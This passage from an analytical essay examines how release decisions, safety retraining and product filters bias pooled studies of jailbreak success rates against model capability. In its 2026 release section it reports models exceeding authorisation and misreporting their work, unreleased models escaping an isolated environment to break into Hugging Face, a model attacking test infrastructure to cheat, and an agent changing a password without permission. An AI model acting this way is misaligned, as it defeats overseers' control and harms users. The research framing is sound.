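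The analyst can also use the remaining families to predict the ASRs of the missing one. Panfilov and colleagues made a similar forecast for the closed reasoning models, but they highlighted the Qwen2.5 curve because it predicted best, and choosing the best of several curves after seeing the results exaggerates the success. The other curves could have given very different forecasts. For a target exactly as capable as its attacker, the line for Qwen2.5-72B gives an ASR of 94%, the one for Llama-3-70B 52%, and the one for Llama-2-70B 5%. Predicting each family in turn and publishing the average error would show how well a pooled curve predicts the ASRs of a developer's models when none of them were used to fit it.

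## What is lost when only released models can be studied?

Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of their main fit, but those models are public, so a reader can put them back and see how much the result changes. Nobody outside a company can do this with a model the company trained but never released. The models in a pooled study depend on which ones developers release, what the form of release lets researchers do with them, and which ones researchers choose to test. Any of these steps distorts the result most when it excludes models because of both their capability and their susceptibility to attack.

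### Release, access and choice

Different tests need different kinds of access. A jailbreak needs only a way to send text and read the reply. A fine-tuning attack needs the weights or access to the developer's fine-tuning service. Many multiple-choice benchmarks need log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each possible answer, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide.

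Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis for this reason, and because some of their testing software didn't work with them. The jailbreak tests need only text, so the capability score kept closed models out. The study's jailbreak correlations therefore don't cover models as capable as GPT-4o. Panfilov and colleagues included closed models, and that difference may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

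A study can also lose models partway through. When Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with training compute, which they had for only 21 of the 26 chat models, the correlations with jailbreak resistance kept their sign but shrank to between a third and a half of their size (−15.2%, −22.5% and −9.2% for the three attacks). Compute may be a worse guide to susceptibility than capability is, or the five missing models may have accounted for much of the trend. Readers can't check the second explanation from the published figures.

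### Four kinds of model

To see what a release filter does, suppose developers have trained forty models, ten of each kind below, and the ASR depends only on safety training.

| | Weak safety training | Strong safety training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| High capability | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Suppose that developers withhold the ten capable models with weak training, because a capable model that helps attackers could do real harm. The released low-capability models still average 40%, but the released high-capability models average 20%. Capability seems to halve the ASR, although it has no effect.

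Adding a perfect indicator of safety training to the regression fixes this. Among models with strong training, the ASR is 20% at both levels of capability, so the regression correctly returns a capability slope of 0 and a training effect of −40 points. But the data no longer include any capable models with weak training. If those ten models had an ASR of 90% instead, the regression on the released models would still return a capability slope of 0, which would be wrong.

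A noisy indicator corrects much less of the bias. If it mislabels two models in every ten, the low-capability models labeled "weak" average 52%, those labeled "strong" average 28%, and the high-capability models average 20% whatever their label. The regression then estimates a capability effect of about −15 points, compared with −20 with no indicator. With all forty models, the same noisy indicator would not bias the capability estimate, because capability and training were unrelated until the withholding created a correlation of 0.5 between them.

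Developers may instead base release decisions on the measured ASR itself. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to capability or training, half the models have an ASR 15 points above the figure in the table and half have one 15 points below. Developers release every low-capability model but withhold any capable model with an ASR above 30%. The only capable models released are those with strong training and an ASR 15 points below the table's figure, which is 5%. The low-capability models with strong training average 20%. Even with a perfect indicator, capability appears to lower the ASR by 15 points.

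The size of the false effect an outside researcher would find depends on where the 15 points come from. If they reflect something lasting about each model, such as a quirk of its pretraining data, they will appear again on a new test. If they come from luck in the developer's choice of test requests, the capable models will have a 20% ASR on a new test with different requests, and the perfect indicator will work again. An analyst should therefore not use ASR figures from the tests a developer used to decide on release.

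Capability and susceptibility both influence whether a developer releases a model, which makes release a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Holding a collider constant creates a misleading association between the variables that affect it. A pooled study holds release constant, even if no one chose to, because it includes only released models.

The direction of the false association depends on the rule that developers follow. The table applies four rules to the same forty models.

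| Models withheld | Low-capability average | High-capability average | Apparent effect of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Capable models with weak training | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Less capable models with weak training | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| All models with weak training | 20% | 20% | 0 |

A developer might withhold less capable models with weak safety training because nobody would want a model that is neither useful nor safe. The released models with weak safety training are then the more capable ones, so capability appears to increase susceptibility to attack. If developers instead withhold every weakly trained model, the capability slope is correct, but safety training no longer varies, so a regression can't estimate its effect.

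### Range restriction

A filter can also hide a real relationship by narrowing the range of the data. Suppose that capability and the logit of the ASR have a correlation of r = 0.6 across all models, and that the spread of capability among the tested models is only half as large (u = 0.5). If the filter depends on capability alone and the relationship is a straight line, the slope does not change, but the correlation falls to

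ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.3 / √0.73 = 0.35

To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, a study would then need about 60 independent models instead of about 20.

Safety tests before release narrow the range of the outcome instead. If the spread of the logit ASR is half as large among released models, the correlation again falls to 0.35, but the slope shrinks too, to

u² / (1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.25 / 0.73 = 34%

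of its true size. Strict release tests would therefore tend to make susceptibility look unrelated to everything, capability included.

The restriction to released models matters most for attacks that developers already know about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the safety work on its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that the company retested the model before release on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A pooled study that relies on well-known jailbreaks therefore measures something close to the developer's own pre-release test, and new attacks might rank the same models differently.

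### Release decisions in 2026

Companies have recently withheld or delayed several systems because of safety tests. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, she told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name.

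This is close to the rule in the four-cell example, since a capable model with a safety problem was never released to the public. But this model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work, which is a different problem from being easy to jailbreak. Leaving it out distorts a regression of jailbreak success on capability only to the extent that models with one of these weaknesses tend to have the other.

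The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a more direct link. OpenAI released it in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on Astra and a sibling model. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". It changed a vulnerable model after measuring the vulnerability, rather than withholding it.

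Repeating safety training until a model reaches a target attack success rate (ASR) can hide the effects of both capability and training, even if developers fully disclose their alignment training. Suppose two models have ASRs of 60% and 80% before any extra safety training, and the second is more capable. Each round of training cuts the ASR by 20 points, and the developer stops when it reaches 20%. The first model gets two rounds and the second gets three. Both end at 20%, so a regression on the released models would show no effect of capability or training, although capability added 20 points and each round removed 20.

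Some models are never released. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated. OpenAI's safety overview also mentions an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. A model that fails this evaluation may leave no public trace, so the number of withheld models and their attack success rates are unknown.

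According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards before release. The rule is therefore stricter for more capable models, as in the four-cell example. When the slowdown began in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. If so, this filter probably had little effect on the samples of Ren and colleagues and of Panfilov and colleagues, which contain only models from 2025 or earlier. It will matter more for studies of the current generation of models.

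Meta's case is less clear-cut because the company delayed a product whose underlying model was already known. It held back Muse, an agent that operates apps on a user's behalf, for several months over safety, but had unveiled the model, Muse Spark, in April. According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Meta's chief executive decided in August that Muse was ready, fearing a rival start-up's popular agent, although tests had found problems such as a password changed without permission. Meta launched it on 8 September. A spokesperson disputed that pressure from the rival drove the decision. If the account is right, the risk a company accepts depends partly on its competitors, so an analyst can't model release as a fixed risk threshold.

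Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Because the pause applies to all new advanced models, it mainly cuts off the top of the capability range for a time. This range restriction does less harm to the slope than withholding only the models that did badly in tests.

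Selection is probably strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't correct a mistake after release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason when he postponed the company's first open-weight model in years in 2025, writing, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI later released the model as GPT-OSS, after testing how it behaved under adversarial fine-tuning.

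GPT-OSS-20B is one of the exceptions that could help separate capability from alignment training. But before releasing it, OpenAI tested it on an outcome very similar to the one in the fine-tuning regressions. If OpenAI had found it easy to corrupt, it might have trained the model further or not released it.

### The model and the product around it

A closed model is released to the public as part of a product, which may also contain separate filters. For Astra, OpenAI combines the refusals the model learned in training with classifiers that look for misuse, and it later detects and disrupts abusive accounts. An attack on Astra through the ordinary service therefore tests all of these defenses at once, while an attack on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer tests only the weights.

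If the filter catches a share c of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, then

ASR of the product = ASR of the model × (1 − c)

Suppose every model in a pooled study has an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% without filters, but the most capable models are closed products whose filters catch 75% of the harmful answers. Their measured ASR would be 10%, and the 30-point gap would look like an effect of capability in a regression. Adding an indicator for closed products helps only if some capable models have no filter or some weaker ones do. Otherwise the indicator is collinear with the capability score.

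This effect can be large. Based on tests it ran after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If that is right, the same models would look dangerous without those safeguards and harmless with them.

Results reported in the same document can come from different set-ups. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as an improvement in the model itself. The document also reports a simulated cyber test in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, with the production safeguards prevented from intervening. A third set of results, on writing exploits for known security flaws, is for Astra with the wider permissions that OpenAI gives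 approved security testers. All three are legitimate measurements, but a pooled study should not treat them as the same variable.

The measured ASR may also depend on which account sends the requests. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account looks like a misuser, so the service might begin to refuse more during the experiment. The order of the requests would then affect the result, and an ordinary user's first attempt might succeed more often than the published ASR suggests. Researchers can check for this by repeating the early requests at the end, or by asking the developer whether it has flagged the account.

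The ASR of the whole product, filters included, is the right number for judging how much harmful help the public can get from a service. To study whether capability makes a model easier to jailbreak, researchers would instead need the developer to switch the filters off or report how often they intervened. Outsiders can estimate the effect of one filter by attacking an open-weight model twice, once on their own computer and once through a hosted service that adds screening, but that estimate may not carry over to another company's filter.

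### What would help

The most useful remedy would be for developers to publish results for models they did not release. In the four-cell example, the average ASR of the withheld models would be enough to restore the correct comparison. For a real pooled study, the developer would have to run the same attacks with the same judge and product filters off, and also report a capability score. The public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on two unnamed evaluations, which is not enough to add a row to the table. Companies usually put safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a release, so a shelved model may never get one.

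Developers could also report only some of their unreleased models, which would add another selection effect. They could avoid this by committing in advance to report every model that reaches a fixed stage, such as the evaluation OpenAI requires before internal use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would produce some of the missing data. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. Pooled studies would benefit only if someone published comparable results. The proposal would also let regulators block releases. If they blocked every model above a published threshold, such as an ASR of 30%,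 analysts could use truncated regression, which allows for a known cut-off but still assumes a particular shape for the unobserved part of the distribution.

Analysts who don't know the rule can try a selection model, often named after the economist James Heckman. It fits two equations together:

released if g0 + g1 × capability + g2 × W + u > 0

logit(ASR) = b0 + b1 × capability + e

W is something that affects release but not susceptibility, and u and e stand for everything the equations leave out. If developers tend to withhold models that are unexpectedly easy to attack, u and e have a negative correlation ρ, and the released models have a negative e on average. When u and e are jointly normal and u has a variance of 1, that average is

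ρσ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where σ is the standard deviation of e, z is the predicted part of the release equation, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. With ρσ = −0.5, it comes to −0.10 for models that had a 90% chance of release and −0.40 for models that had a 50% chance. If the first group is the less capable one, capability appears to lower the log-odds of a successful attack by 0.30 when it does nothing. That would turn an ASR of 40% into 33%. Adding the estimated term to the regression as another column removes the bias.

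The method needs the capability score and value of W for every unreleased model, though not its ASR. W must also plausibly affect release without directly affecting ASR. A rival's launch may not meet this condition. Going by the account of Muse, it can hurry a release without changing the model, but a hurried developer may also cut safety training short, which would affect ASR directly. Without W, the correction term is nearly a linear function of capability, so the two are nearly collinear.

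Bounds need fewer assumptions but give less precise answers. Suppose developers withheld a share w of the capable models. The average ASR of all capable models is then at least (1 − w) × the released average, if every attack on the withheld models failed, and at most that figure plus w, if every attack succeeded. In the four-cell example, w is 0.5 and the released average is 20%, so the full average is between 10% and 60%. The less capable models average 40%, so the true effect of capability is between −30 and +20 points. An analyst who assumes that the withheld models are no safer than the released capable ones, and no easier to attack than the worst released model (60%), can narrow this range to between −20 and 0 points.

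The same calculation gives the share of models that would have to be withheld to overturn a result. If released capable models have an average ASR of 20%, the true average could be 40% only if w, the withheld share, is at least 0.25, since 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 100% = 40%. If developers withheld fewer than a quarter of their capable models, the finding that capable models have lower ASRs would hold even if every withheld model had an ASR of 100%.

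The share of models withheld, w, is hard to determine because it depends on what counts as a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and held back GPT-6.1, so w is one third if each version counts once. But w is arguably zero if GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1, and close to one if every checkpoint saved during training counts as a model. A study that reports bounds therefore has to define first which models it would have tested if it had access to all of them.
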